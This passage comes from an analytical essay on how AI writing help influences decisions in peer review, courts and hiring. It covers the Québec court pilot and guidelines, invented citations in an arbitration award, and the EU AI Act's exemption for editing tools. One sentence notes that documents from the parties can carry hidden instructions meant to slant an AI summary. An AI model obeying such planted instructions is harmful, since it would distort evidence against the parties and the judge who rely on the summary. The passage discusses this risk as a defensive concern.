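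Having several reviewers dilutes whatever influence remains. If one of a paper's four reviewers uses AI and gives a score 0.25 points higher as a result, the paper's average rises by about 0.06. Based on Sharma and colleagues' estimates of how ICLR's acceptance decisions vary with the average score, that rise would increase the odds of acceptance by about 23%. A 50% chance of acceptance would become 55%, and a 5% chance would become about 6%. Reviewers who used AI were most lenient towards papers that had little chance anyway, so the typical effect on decisions should be smaller than in the borderline case.

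Averaging scores dilutes an AI's influence on one reviewer only if the other reviewers judge independently. If all four used AI and each scored a paper a quarter of a point higher as a result, the average would rise by the full quarter point. The area chair might then raise the acceptance threshold for every paper, which would cancel a uniform increase but not one that favours weak papers. A teacher who grades alone has no colleagues to dilute an AI's influence, so a result from peer review shouldn't reassure a school.

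### When the area chair uses AI

An area chair's metareview is closer to the decision than any single review, and AI use is more common in metareviews. Sharma and colleagues classed about 49% of ICLR 2025 metareviews as AI-aided. After allowing for average score, disagreement among reviewers and research area, they found that the odds of acceptance were about 24% higher for papers with AI-aided metareviews. For a paper with a 50% chance of acceptance, that is a rise to 55%.

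The area chairs don't seem to have copied a model's recommendations. When Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o the reviews of 230 ICLR papers and asked it for metareviews, it recommended accepting 44, while the conference had accepted 107. If area chairs had followed advice like this, papers with AI-aided metareviews would have been rejected more often.

A chair's decision could also affect whether the chair uses AI. A chair who has decided to accept a paper may feel free to let an AI write the explanation, since few authors complain about an acceptance. A chair who rejects a paper may write the explanation personally, in case the authors reply angrily. In that case the AI would change only the prose. A conference could test whether AI help affects decisions by having chairs record their recommendations before they write the metareviews, and then allowing AI help for a random half of the papers.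 If chairs changed their recommendations more often on those papers, or mostly in one direction, the AI help would have affected the decisions.

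## AI help in drafting judgments and legal documents

Lawyers search judgments for rules, so they rely on the exact wording in a way that few readers of a metareview ever will. In common-law systems, a higher court's reasons bind lower courts that face the same legal question, and in other systems they are often persuasive. A later court has to work from the written reasons because it can't ask the judge to explain them, whereas a hiring committee puzzled by an assessment can phone the manager who wrote it.

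In a survey of 112 American federal judges, 60% said they used AI for judicial work, according to Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*. One in three allowed or encouraged their staff to use it, and one in five prohibited it.

### A polished sentence and the next case

Suppose a landlord ignored a damp bedroom for four months and the tenant stopped paying rent. The judge finds for the tenant and writes, "On these facts, a tenant who has reported damp may withhold rent for any month in which the landlord took no reasonable steps to repair it." The judge asks an AI assistant to tighten the sentence, and it returns, "A tenant who has reported damp may withhold rent until the landlord repairs it."

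The tenant keeps four months' rent under either wording, so a judge who checks the new version against the case at hand will find nothing wrong with it.

A year later, a different landlord's tenant reports damp. The landlord books a roofer the next day, but no roofer can start for three months. Under the judge's original sentence, the tenant would owe rent for those months because the landlord was taking reasonable steps, but under the polished sentence the tenant owes nothing. At $1,000 a month, the edit costs the landlord $3,000. It also removed the words "On these facts", which the landlord's lawyer could have used to argue that the first ruling covered only landlords who do nothing.

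The second court might still limit the rule, since courts consider the facts of an earlier case as well as its wording. But the landlord now has to win an argument that the original sentence would have settled.

To detect the edit's influence, researchers would have to give each version of the judgment to readers as a precedent and ask them to decide new disputes near its limits. Comparing only the verdicts in the first case would show no counterfactual influence. The same applies to a contract, except that the new disputes would be between the people who signed it.

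### What Québec's pilot measured

The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) describes a trial in which 22 of the court's judges used nine AI assistants from 8 December 2025 to 16 March 2026. The judges held 893 sessions, 479 of them with a writing assistant that revised and rephrased text. The other assistants translated passages, found articles in legal codes, corrected the form of citations or gave technical support.

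In its *Artificial intelligence governance framework* (2025), the Superior Court of Québec ruled out using AI assistants to draft judgments, interpret texts, summarise large texts or help judges decide. It also told judges not to enter confidential information about ongoing cases. A judge could perhaps still have used an assistant to polish a passage of reasoning after removing the names, but the published figures don't show how often anyone did.

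Nineteen judges answered the final survey. Sixteen of them (84%) agreed that the assistants had been useful "without undermining my professional autonomy or judgment", two were neutral and one disagreed. No judge reported that AI had influenced a judicial decision.

The 84% is hard to interpret because the statement covers both the judge's independence and the tools' usefulness. A judge who felt fully independent but found the tools useless would have to disagree. All seven judges who had access throughout agreed, as did five of the six who started late, but only four of the six who lost access before the end. Only one judge in that last group thought the tools had made a concrete contribution to their work, while all seven with full access did. The lower agreement among those who lost access may therefore reflect disappointment with the tools rather than a sense that the AI had interfered.

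The lack of reported influence is also weak evidence. To report it, a judge would have had to notice the influence, which people in other experiments often failed to do, and then tell their own court about something the court had forbidden in its first principle for the project.

Court staff tested whether the writing assistant preserved meaning by running ten texts through it, and gave it an average of 9.8 out of 10 for fidelity. But if the assistant seriously altered one text in ten, a test of ten texts would contain no such alteration about a third of the time. At that rate, around 48 of the 479 sessions would have included one, assuming one text per session. A score out of ten may also understate serious errors in legal writing. The polished sentence about damp keeps the tenant, the report of damp and the right to withhold rent, so an evaluator might give it an eight or a nine. The court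 acknowledges that its staff judged the answers by the expectations of whoever wrote the test questions.

The court documented fewer than ten *hallucinations*, cases where an assistant presented false information as fact, and called the problem marginal relative to the 893 sessions. But the judges' conversations were private, so staff could count only errors they or the judges noticed. In one test, the citation assistant invented the first name of a journal article's author, which a busy reader could easily miss. The rules required judges to verify everything, yet four of the 19 respondents disagreed that the answers needed significant verification.

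Six of the 19 also said they had used the assistants to summarise texts or documents. They may have summarised only short ones, which the rules didn't exclude. The court notes that instructions built into an assistant can't stop a determined user.

The Superior Court of Québec says in its public summary that the pilot showed AI can be integrated into judicial work without compromising judges' independence. The pilot provides much better evidence for two other claims, that judges want help with language and that a court can build restricted tools for them. Nobody compared judges' original texts with the edited ones, recorded how much edited text ended up in judgments, or checked whether any case came out differently.

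### How a court could test for influence

The court had planned a control group but dropped it because the weekly meetings and individual support for participants left too little capacity to run one properly. Only 22 of the 42 judges who volunteered took part. The court could have asked the other 20 to do some of the same written tasks as a comparison, without attending any meetings.

As with planted errors, those tasks should use closed or invented files, which would also keep judges' deliberations on real cases private. Each judge would read a file, record a decision and write a page of reasons without AI. A coin toss would then determine whether the judge revised the page with the assistant or spent the same time revising it alone. Lawyers who didn't know which method the judge had used would compare the original with the revision, claim by claim.

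Next, other judges would each treat one of the revised pages as a precedent and use it to decide a few short disputes, such as the case of the landlord who was waiting for a roofer. Several judges should receive each version, because judges who read the same page may still decide differently. If the AI revisions lead to different decisions from the hand revisions more often than this variation explains, the assistant has changed the law that later readers take from the page. The hand revisions are needed for comparison because judges also change their meaning when they rewrite.

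A separate experiment could test whether having the assistant available while working on a file changes the judge's decision. All the volunteers would decide the same 12 closed files, half of them with the assistant and half without. By the approximation used earlier, detecting a 20-point shift from a 50% success rate takes about 100 independent decisions in each group. If one judge's decisions have a correlation of 0.05 with each other, that rises to about 155 decisions, or 13 judges per group, so the 42 volunteers would be enough.

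Detecting a 10-point shift would take four times as many judges, about 52 per group, and the two groups together would include more than half of the court's roughly 197 judges. Polishing usually comes after the judge has decided, so its effect on the verdict is probably even smaller. The court would therefore learn more from the experiment with revised reasons, in which each page can lead to several later decisions.

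The pilot's staggered start dates would suit either experiment if the court assigned them at random, since judges still waiting for access could serve as the comparison group.

### What Québec's judges may use AI for

The province's four levels of court adopted common guidelines on 31 August 2026 and announced them on 4 September. Their announcement, *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), describes the guidelines as recommendations. The guidelines, *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, divide the work as follows.

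| Kind of work | What judges may consider, under strict conditions | What judges should not use AI for |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Correcting, rephrasing or translating their own text, except draft judgments | Writing any part of the analysis or the order |
| Facts | Building a chronology from facts the judge has already identified | Analysing facts, weighing evidence or assessing credibility |
| Summaries | Describing what a witness or document said | Selecting what is relevant, decisive or credible |
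| Research | Finding information in a specified document | Legal reasoning, or seeking outside information that could affect the decision and that the parties have not debated |

The exception for draft judgments is easy to overlook. CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026) lists rephrasing text judges have already written among the permitted tasks, and mentions only several paragraphs later that judges should not give draft judgments to AI tools. *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026) also notes this ban, but concludes that judges may polish "text a judge has already reasoned out". A judge who relied on that phrase might paste in the paragraph about damp, which is the kind of text the exception covers.

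For doubtful cases, the four courts say judges must not use AI if the purpose or effect is to determine the legal outcome, assess credibility, interpret disputed facts or their relevance, or formulate the reasons for a decision. If in doubt, judges should not use it.

Including effects rightly makes this a demanding test. A judge who asks only for better grammar has an innocent purpose, but the edit could still change a tenant's rights. The test is hard to apply because the judge can't know an edit's effect before seeing the edit, and may not recognise the effect afterwards. The flat exclusion of draft judgments is much easier to apply, because a judge knows in advance whether a text is a draft judgment.

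The rule on summaries will be harder to follow. The courts distinguish descriptive selection, which reports who said what and in what order, from normative selection, which picks out what matters. But anyone who reduces two days of testimony to a page has to judge what is relevant, because most of it must be left out. A judge could avoid some of the problem by naming the topics first and asking for everything the witness said about each. The courts also require judges to check AI output against their notes, the recording or the original document. This should catch invented testimony, but a judge looking for omissions would have to go through nearly all the source, and the courts concede that checking can cancel out the time saved.

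An annex contains an eight-step checklist, and a judge who answers "uncertain" should usually not proceed. In one step, the judge states whether they formed their own analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it. That record would be the best available evidence if someone later questioned who had made the decision. However, the checklist is optional, and the courts state that compliance does not require it.

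The courts also warn that documents from the parties may contain hidden instructions to an AI system. The ICML organisers used this method to catch reviewers, but a party to a lawsuit could use it to slant a summary.

In *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (Canadian Lawyer, 2026), Dmitry Shniger objects that the courts list prohibitions without showing judges how to use the technology properly. The table shows this is somewhat overstated, but the guidelines give little practical instruction on the permitted tasks. According to the guidelines, the courts have no approved, secure tool to offer, although in April the Superior Court had recommended extending its AI assistants to more judges. In the meantime, judges who want help may turn to commercial chatbots, which the pilot was meant to replace.

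Lee points out that judges don't have to disclose that they used AI, so a losing party may see no sign of it except a citation that turns out to be wrong. The cases that become public will therefore mostly involve careless use and obvious errors. If an AI changed a qualifier while polishing a judgment, and this changed someone's rights, there would be no such error to reveal it.

### Invented citations in decisions

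*Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (Vernier, 2026) reports that by November 2026, Canadian courts had noted faulty use of AI in 284 judgments, 37 of them in Québec. Courts have penalised lawyers and parties for submitting invented cases. Two Québec disputes raise the more serious problem of invented citations in the decision itself, but only one has produced a finding about AI.

The unresolved dispute concerns a Superior Court judgment of more than $120 million in a commercial fraud case. National Magazine's *Where's the source for this?* reports that the defendants have appealed and allege that the judgment cites Supreme Court of Canada cases that don't exist. It adds that nobody has confirmed that AI was involved. Lee nevertheless states as fact that the judge used AI. The Superior Court of Québec declines to comment while the appeal is pending, except to note that the judgment predates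 the pilot and so had nothing to do with the pilot's tools.

The other dispute was a private arbitration in which a care home claimed about $1.2 million in payments. The contract gave the home 90 days to send a written notice of disagreement, but it took nearly three years, so the arbitrator dismissed the claim. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026), Justice Martin Sheehan of the Superior Court annulled the arbitrator's decision.

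The arbitrator had supported his own legal reasoning with one article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration award. The article could not be found, and the court decisions and the award did not exist. Sheehan found it more likely than not that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and failed to review the result. Sheehan considered the invented references sufficient proof that AI was involved, although the care home's opponent argued that only an expert could establish this.

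The parties were entitled to a decision by the arbitrator they had chosen, and an annulment of this kind does not depend on whether that arbitrator got the law right. Sheehan could not reconsider the merits. He rejected a separate argument that the contract's deadline was contrary to public policy, citing an appeal ruling that had upheld a similar notice requirement. Barry Sookman (2026) connects Sheehan's annulment to the maxim that whoever decides must hear the case, which also underlies the *Morgan* decision described earlier.

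Sheehan also concluded that the failure had probably affected the result substantially, because a closer check of the citations might have changed the arbitrator's mind. The evidence for this counterfactual influence is mixed. The appeal ruling on notice requirements suggests that an arbitrator working alone could also have dismissed the claim. But a different arbitrator had reached a different result in another dispute that raised the same question, which makes a different outcome here quite plausible. That disagreement is also an example of human noise. The evidence that the arbitrator had stopped checking is much stronger than the evidence that this changed the outcome.

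Sheehan did not ban AI from drafting. He wrote that an award might survive if the AI's contribution was minimal or concerned a less important issue, and that a court should weigh the nature of the failure, the integrity of the process and the effect on the award.

### Why writing the reasons is part of deciding

An AI draft can do harm even if it only explains a conclusion the judge has already reached. Sheehan's ruling cites an appeal court's observation that decision makers often discover that a first impression was wrong when they try to write reasons for it. For example, a judge might decide to believe a witness, start to explain why, and find that the dates don't fit. An AI asked to justify the same conclusion may produce a fluent paragraph that passes over the dates, and the judge then loses that chance to notice the problem.

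If this is right, AI drafting can change outcomes even when the AI never suggests one, because judges would keep some decisions they would otherwise have abandoned. An experiment could test this by having judges record a provisional decision on a closed file. Half of them, chosen at random, would then write the reasons themselves, while the other half would revise an AI draft that supports their decision. A higher rate of reversal among those who wrote their own reasons would support the appeal court's observation, but an independent panel would also need to review the files to judge whether the reversals were improvements.

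*You Couldn’t Make it Up*, a commentary in Administrative Law Matters, suggests that AI could help officials justify decisions more clearly than they would alone, but warns that a lazy official might let it make the decision. Clearer reasons would help someone who can't understand why their permit was refused. But careful written reasons have also served as evidence that someone thought carefully, and that evidence weakens once a tool can write a good text for anyone, as with applicants' cover letters. An appeal court may then trust a decision more than it should because the explanation is polished.

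### A lawsuit that left the question open

In a 2026 lawsuit, T. Matthew Phillips sued a Nevada judge who had presided over his family-law case. Berman (2026) reports in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made* that Phillips accused her of having "relied wholly" on AI and so unlawfully delegating her duty to decide. The court didn't need to determine whether she had done so.

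On 12 August 2026, federal judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the suit permanently. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* explains that American judges are immune from civil liability unless they act entirely without jurisdiction or the act is not judicial. Phillips argued that a ruling made wholly by AI fell under both exceptions. Navarro disagreed, because issuing a decision in a pending case is a normal part of a judge's job. She did not decide whether the state judge had used AI, or whether judges are allowed to use it.

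The case is therefore not evidence that a judge delegated a decision, and it does not establish that delegation is lawful. Judicial immunity protects judges from personal lawsuits by losing parties, and it would serve little purpose if a plaintiff could defeat it merely by alleging AI use. Immunity does not prevent an appeal, which challenges the ruling rather than seeking money from the judge.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the question in Navarro involved only formal authority, while the question in Sheehan was whether the arbitrator had kept real authority. The two rulings are compatible because Navarro concerned a judge's personal liability and Sheehan concerned the validity of an award.

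### Clerks, copied arguments and AI drafts

Judges already get help with their writing, so the fair comparison for a judge using AI is a judge with human help. Sheehan accepts that decision makers may use researchers, law clerks and translators, as long as nobody else takes control of writing the reasons. They may also consult colleagues.

Canadian courts have even tolerated extensive copying. Lee describes *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Centre*, in which a trial judge copied large parts of the plaintiffs' written arguments almost word for word. The Supreme Court of Canada held that copying doesn't automatically invalidate a judgment. Courts presume that the judge did the job, and this presumption fails only if a reasonable person would conclude that the judge did not consider the issues and decide them independently.

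Lee thinks a judgment written with AI would probably fail this test, but that seems too broad. A judge who checked each paragraph of an AI draft against the evidence and corrected its errors would have considered the issues at least as well as one who copied a party's argument. There is still a reason to be stricter about AI. The other side could answer the plaintiffs' arguments before the judge adopted them, while neither party sees an AI draft until it has become the judgment.

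A judge can ask a clerk why the phrase "no reasonable steps" has disappeared from a draft, and a good clerk will ask first whether the judge meant to remove it. Clerks can also read the whole file. But they have opinions and ambitions of their own, and a judge short of time may approve a clerk's draft as quickly as a chatbot's.

Clerks often stay for only a year or two, so researchers can measure their influence by examining whether a judge's decisions shift when the clerks change. This comparison is weakened because judges choose their clerks. A judge whose views are moving to the right may hire more conservative clerks, and the decisions would then change along with the staff even if no clerk had persuaded the judge of anything.

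Changes of AI model could give a cleaner comparison, because judges don't choose them. Before the Québec pilot started, the supplier replaced the model behind the assistants, and their behaviour changed so much that staff had to retest them all. A court could give the next update to a random half of its judges a few months early and compare the two groups' decisions on the same closed files. This would measure how much the choice of model affects decisions, but not the total effect of AI help. If the effect is no larger than the difference between one clerk and another, courts could reasonably regard it as a kind of influence they already tolerate.

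Even then, an assistant could affect the law more than clerks do. In a court of nearly 200 judges, clerks' different preferences in wording will partly offset one another. If all those judges use the same assistant, and it tends to drop phrases such as "on these facts", the omissions could gradually broaden the rules the whole court lays down.

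## Where the law draws the line between assistance and decision

From December 2027, the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, will regulate software that drafts a judge's reasons much more strictly than software that polishes reasons a judge has already written. It will make a similar distinction in hiring and education. The difference comes from an exception for tools that improve finished human work, which makes sense only if polishing does not change the decision.

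### How the exception works

The Act lists uses of AI in eight areas, including employment, education and the courts, and treats systems intended for those uses as *high-risk*. These systems remain legal, but according to Data Protection Report (2026), a law-firm blog, the *provider*, generally the company that develops the system, must manage its risks, document it in detail and declare that it meets the requirements before selling it. An organisation that uses the system must tell people that it is used in decisions about them, and must assign competent staff to oversee it.

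Article 6(3) exempts some of these systems. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 6*, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exception applies to systems intended to do any of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate files
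- improve the result of "a previously completed human activity"
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a finished human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment, for instance by indexing the documents

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it fits this list. *Profiling* means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work. Correcting the commas in a job assessment isn't profiling, even though the text is full of personal data, because the correction isn't meant to evaluate anyone. But most recruitment systems profile people in some way, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). The exception will therefore cover fewer of them than its wording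 suggests.

The Act's preamble describes *material influence* as an effect on the substance of a decision, and therefore on its outcome. This is close to counterfactual influence, but the provider doesn't have to measure it. In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission explains that a system needs to meet only one of the four conditions, with no separate assessment of its risks. It adds that providers must interpret the conditions narrowly and in light of the rule on material influence. This leaves some doubt about how to classify a tool that meets one of the conditions on paper but demonstrably changes outcomes.

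A provider can't take an AI system out of the high-risk category just by requiring a person to approve its output. The Commission reasons that human involvement can't change what the system is for. For decisions about pay or working conditions, the rules also cover cases where a person formally makes the decision but relies significantly on the system. Here the Commission is considering what Aghion and Tirole call real authority.

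### Draft guidelines and a later start

The Act required the European Commission to issue guidelines on these rules by 2 February 2026. The Commission published a draft on 19 May, and consultation closed on 23 July. According to Secure Privacy (2026), a software vendor's blog, the Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026. A short search found no final version by early December. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

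The duties for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. By October, only one of the standards for high-risk systems was ready. From 2 December 2027, some organisations that use high-risk systems will also have to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is taking comments on a template for these assessments until 15 January 2027.

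Nobody has yet had to defend the exception before a regulator. Providers have a year to decide whether their editing tools qualify for it, and the only guidance so far is a draft.

### What counts as improving finished work

The Commission sets three requirements for the second condition, which matters most for edits. A person must have completed an activity, such as an assessment. That activity must have produced a result. The AI must improve that result, for example by making it clearer without changing the conclusion.

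The AI may verify or refine a person's work but not replace it or produce a materially different result. The Commission adds that an improvement should not change "the rights, protection, legal or economic position" of people affected by the output or by decisions based on it.

One of the Commission's examples closely resembles the story of the manager's "probably". A consultancy's managers decide whom to recommend for promotion, give ratings and write their justifications. An AI assistant then improves the language, makes the style consistent and flags possibly biased wording. Company policy requires the managers to check the result. The Commission treats this assistant as exempt because it doesn't change outcomes or scores, or create new content.

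This arrangement would have better protected the manager in the story. A separate rating of "probably ready" would have survived the edit, and the committee could have noticed that the text sounded more confident than the rating. Without a rating, the sentence was the result of the manager's assessment, and the AI changed it. The edit also changed the candidates' economic position, since one of them got the job because of it.

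The requirement that the work be complete also excludes many writing assistants. In the experiments by Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, the assistant suggested sentences while people were still working out what to write. A tool like that doesn't improve a finished assessment, and neither does one that turns a manager's notes into a full report. The Commission's condition therefore follows the distinction between an edit and a draft fairly closely, but it depends on when people use a tool. A provider can't fully control that, because a manager can open the same assistant before or after making up their mind.

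Summaries fit the exception less easily. The Commission accepts that a summary merely prepares for an assessment only if the output is a general input, such as a reference to the relevant law, and not an evaluation of the particular case. It exempts a tool that organises the information in CVs into a searchable database, but not one that produces competence profiles on which shortlisting depends. A one-page summary of each finalist falls between the two. It resembles the database if it lists jobs and dates, but is much closer to a competence profile if it opens with the candidate's strengths and leaves out a missed deadline, even if it includes no score.

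### How the Commission classifies similar tools

The draft's examples put tools that do similar work on different sides of the line.

| Setting | Exempt | High-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Improving the style of a judgment without changing its content | Drafting a judgment or its reasoning |
| Education | Checking an exam for grammar, ambiguity and consistency with the rubric | Proposing grades that count towards a final result |
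| Recruitment | Writing a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications | Deciding which qualifications the job needs, or scoring applicants' answers |
| Promotion | Polishing a report after the manager has decided | Generating appraisals or rankings for employees' files |

The Commission doubts that a tool for proofreading judgments is on the list of high-risk uses, because its help seems negligible. But this view depends on the tool working "without changing the content". The polished sentence about damp did change the content, and with it the rights of later tenants and landlords. The Commission's concern for people affected by decisions based on the tool's output could arguably extend to them. Québec's courts, by contrast, advise judges not to give draft judgments to AI at all.

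The exam checker raises a similar problem. The Commission exempts it because it doesn't alter the exam's core content or difficulty, and the teacher decides which suggestions to accept. But removing an ambiguity can make a question easier, and some ambiguities are deliberate. A law lecturer may write "Advise the landlord" without saying which claim to discuss, because students are supposed to work that out, and the checker might suggest naming the claim.

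The job description example shows that the Commission also considers who sets the criteria. When a recruiter lists the qualifications, the AI only writes them up, but it helps determine who can get the job if it works them out itself from a general description of the role. The recruitment director's use of Gemini to write his scoring rubric would probably have counted as high-risk in the EU.

Another exempt tool could easily change more outcomes than proofreading. It compares a judge's draft with the case file and flags factual questions that the draft doesn't address. A judge who learns that the draft leaves out a receipt may well reverse the decision. The Commission still exempts the tool, provided that it doesn't assess credibility or suggest how to answer the questions. I think this is right because the judge sees what the tool found and can check the receipt, so the tool influences the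 decision through the judge's own reasoning. Deleting "on these facts" might change only one case in a thousand, but the judge may never notice the deletion.

### Tools for applicants and lawyers

The high-risk category covers tools for people who make decisions, but mostly excludes tools for people who try to persuade them. An AI system that tailors a candidate's CV to a vacancy is outside the category because the candidate, not the employer, controls it. Tools that lawyers use to prepare their clients' submissions are also outside it, because the lawyers aren't acting for the court. A court-appointed expert may be acting for the court, so AI used to prepare that expert's report can be high-risk, while AI used to prepare the opposing party's expert report is not.

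A provider has fewer obligations if its system is outside the category than if it is exempt. An exempt system is still on the list, so its provider has to document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The provider of a CV tool, which is outside the category, doesn't have to do either.

The Commission concedes that a CV tool may indirectly affect a candidate's success. In the marketplace experiment by van Inwegen and colleagues, even a simple writing tool helped more jobseekers find work. Few tools on the exempt list have such strong evidence of material influence.

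There are still good reasons to leave these tools out. The Commission justifies strict rules for recruitment partly by the advantage in power and information that employers have over applicants. Someone who polishes their own CV has no power over anybody else's application, and a judge can hear the other side's reply to an AI-written argument. These reasons show that the category covers tools for which lawmakers want to hold the decision maker's side responsible, rather than every tool that influences a decision.

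### A proofreader that changes conclusions

Suppose a company sells managers a proofreading tool. Its instructions and advertisements promise only clearer language, and the company intends the tool to do only that. But the tool removes an important doubt from one in twenty of the assessments it edits.

Under the Act, a system's *intended purpose* is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The Act treats foreseeable misuse separately. The managers follow the proofreader's instructions exactly, so they aren't misusing it, and the company isn't disguising a decision tool as something else. The tool just does its job badly, and if the exemption depends only on its stated purpose, it stays exempt.

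Models asked only to correct grammar have reversed a writer's reasons, and the exemption removes the duties most likely to reveal such a change. The Commission describes the requirements for high-risk systems as a way to make sure that they work accurately and as intended, but an exempt provider doesn't have to meet them. It must record the system's purpose, why the use is on the list of high-risk uses, which condition for exemption applies and why, and why the system doesn't profile anyone. The Commission doesn't ask for test results, so a company can claim that its proofreader preserves meaning without comparing a single original with its edit.

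The draft requires that the system not be *intended* to produce a materially different result, but the next sentence concerns effects and provides that an improvement should not change anyone's rights or position. A regulator could instead rely on that second sentence to conclude that the proofreader never met the condition. National authorities can review a provider's classification, order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and impose a penalty if it misclassified the system to avoid them. To do this they would need evidence that the edits changed people's positions, and managers who paste text into a chatbot and copy back the result often leave no such evidence.

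The European Commission would treat a general-purpose assistant as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude the listed uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertisements show recruiters using the product. So a general chatbot could be high-risk while a proofreader that uses the same model and makes the same edits is exempt.

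An employer can also become a provider, with a provider's duties, if it uses a general assistant for a high-risk purpose such as screening CVs. A manager who pastes in a finished assessment and asks for better grammar is probably still using the assistant for an exempt task. If the manager then asks which of two finalists is stronger, they are using the same software for a different purpose.

Providers can't avoid the rules by splitting a system into harmless parts. If one module polishes assessments, another summarises them and a third ranks the candidates, the Commission would judge them together. This is sensible, because a small change in the first module can affect everything after it. But this approach applies to parts that a provider has configured to work together. It is less clear what happens when a manager polishes an assessment with one company's tool and the personnel department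 summarises it with another's.

### Purpose or effect

The main argument for classifying tools by purpose is that a company needs to know its duties before the first sale, when there are no effects to measure. The effects also depend on the customer, because careful managers will put back a deleted "probably" that hurried managers would leave out. If effects alone determined the classification, the same product could be high-risk at one firm and exempt at another, and a change in the second firm's workload could alter the product's legal status. Measuring effects on outcomes also takes hundreds of cases or more, which a small company with no customers doesn't have.

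An effect-based rule could also discourage good tools. The checker that reminds a judge about a receipt is useful because it can change the result.

But an edit that loses a candidate a job does the same harm whatever the provider intended. Rules based on a product's intended purpose work best against companies that know what their product will do, and nobody seems to have intended the changes of meaning found in the evidence on editing. Providers also write the documents that define the purpose, so they have an incentive to call a product an editor even when "drafting assistant" would be just as accurate. The Commission's rule against empty disclaimers limits this but doesn't remove the incentive.

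I would still classify tools by purpose before sale, but exempt an editing tool only with evidence that it preserves meaning. A provider can get this evidence without data on hiring outcomes by having blinded readers compare originals and edits claim by claim. If they find no change in meaning in a random sample of 300 edits, the true rate of such changes is probably below about 1% (3/300, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The sample would have to include hesitant and badly written assessments, since those give an editor the most to change. The provider should repeat the test whenever it replaces the underlying model.

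Even a tool that only proofreads could materially influence a hiring decision, because better spelling alone can help a person get hired. But a provider that calls its product a proofreader can reasonably be expected to show that it only proofreads.

### When a score becomes the decision

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already applies, and its test depends largely on what happens in practice. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include cases where the person has explicitly consented. For years, organisations could argue that the article didn't apply because a person made the final decision.

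The Court of Justice weakened that argument in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their credit score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but called the details a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

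The court held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if another party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to seek an explanation from a lender that didn't know how SCHUFA had produced the score.

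The judgment lets a court find that a decision was made before it reached the person who signed it. The lender had formal authority over the loan, but if it refused nearly everyone with a low score, SCHUFA, which produced the score, had much of the real authority. The same reasoning could apply to an AI system that interviews job applicants and rates their skills, if recruiters reject nearly everyone it rates poorly.

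The rule on automated decisions is much harder to apply to an edit. The committee in the story drew strongly on the polished sentence, but the manager had chosen the projects to mention, written the original and approved the new version, so automated processing alone did not produce the assessment. A court would probably reach a different conclusion only if the AI had written the assessment from performance data and the manager had passed it on without reading it.

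"Draws strongly" also has no numerical threshold. Following a score in 99% of cases would surely count, but it isn't clear whether 70% would. Even a high rate of agreement doesn't prove reliance, so the best evidence would come from cases where the score was wrong.

### American and British tests

New York City's hiring law, which the city began to enforce in 2023, covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The tool must produce a simplified output, such as a score, a classification or a recommendation. Under the city's rules, a tool substantially assists or replaces a decision only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion from other factors, including a human decision. An employer using a covered tool must obtain an independent bias audit, publish a summary of it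 and notify candidates.

The rule about weight gives employers certainty, but a score can decide who is hired without being the heaviest criterion. Suppose an employer weights an interview at 40%, a written test at 30% and an AI score at 30%.

| | Interview (40%) | Test (30%) | AI score (30%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 80 | 70 | 60 | 71 |
| Second candidate | 75 | 70 | 80 | 75 |

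The first candidate did better in the interview and equally well in the test, but the second candidate gets the job because of the AI score. The interview has more weight than the score, so the tool seems to fall outside the law, unless the city treats this result as overruling the interview. People may also depart from the stated weights. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people were free to ignore the AI's recommendations but mostly followed them.

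Under New York's definition, it doesn't matter how strongly an edit affects the result, because an edited sentence isn't a score, a classification or a recommendation.

One of California's two sets of rules, its privacy regulations, covers technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision making. Businesses must comply from January 2027. The regulations don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This is a better test than a signature, and a seeded-error test could provide evidence on the review. But the committee in the story didn't know that the file had changed, and it would still pass the legal test easily, since its members read whole files and could have chosen either finalist.

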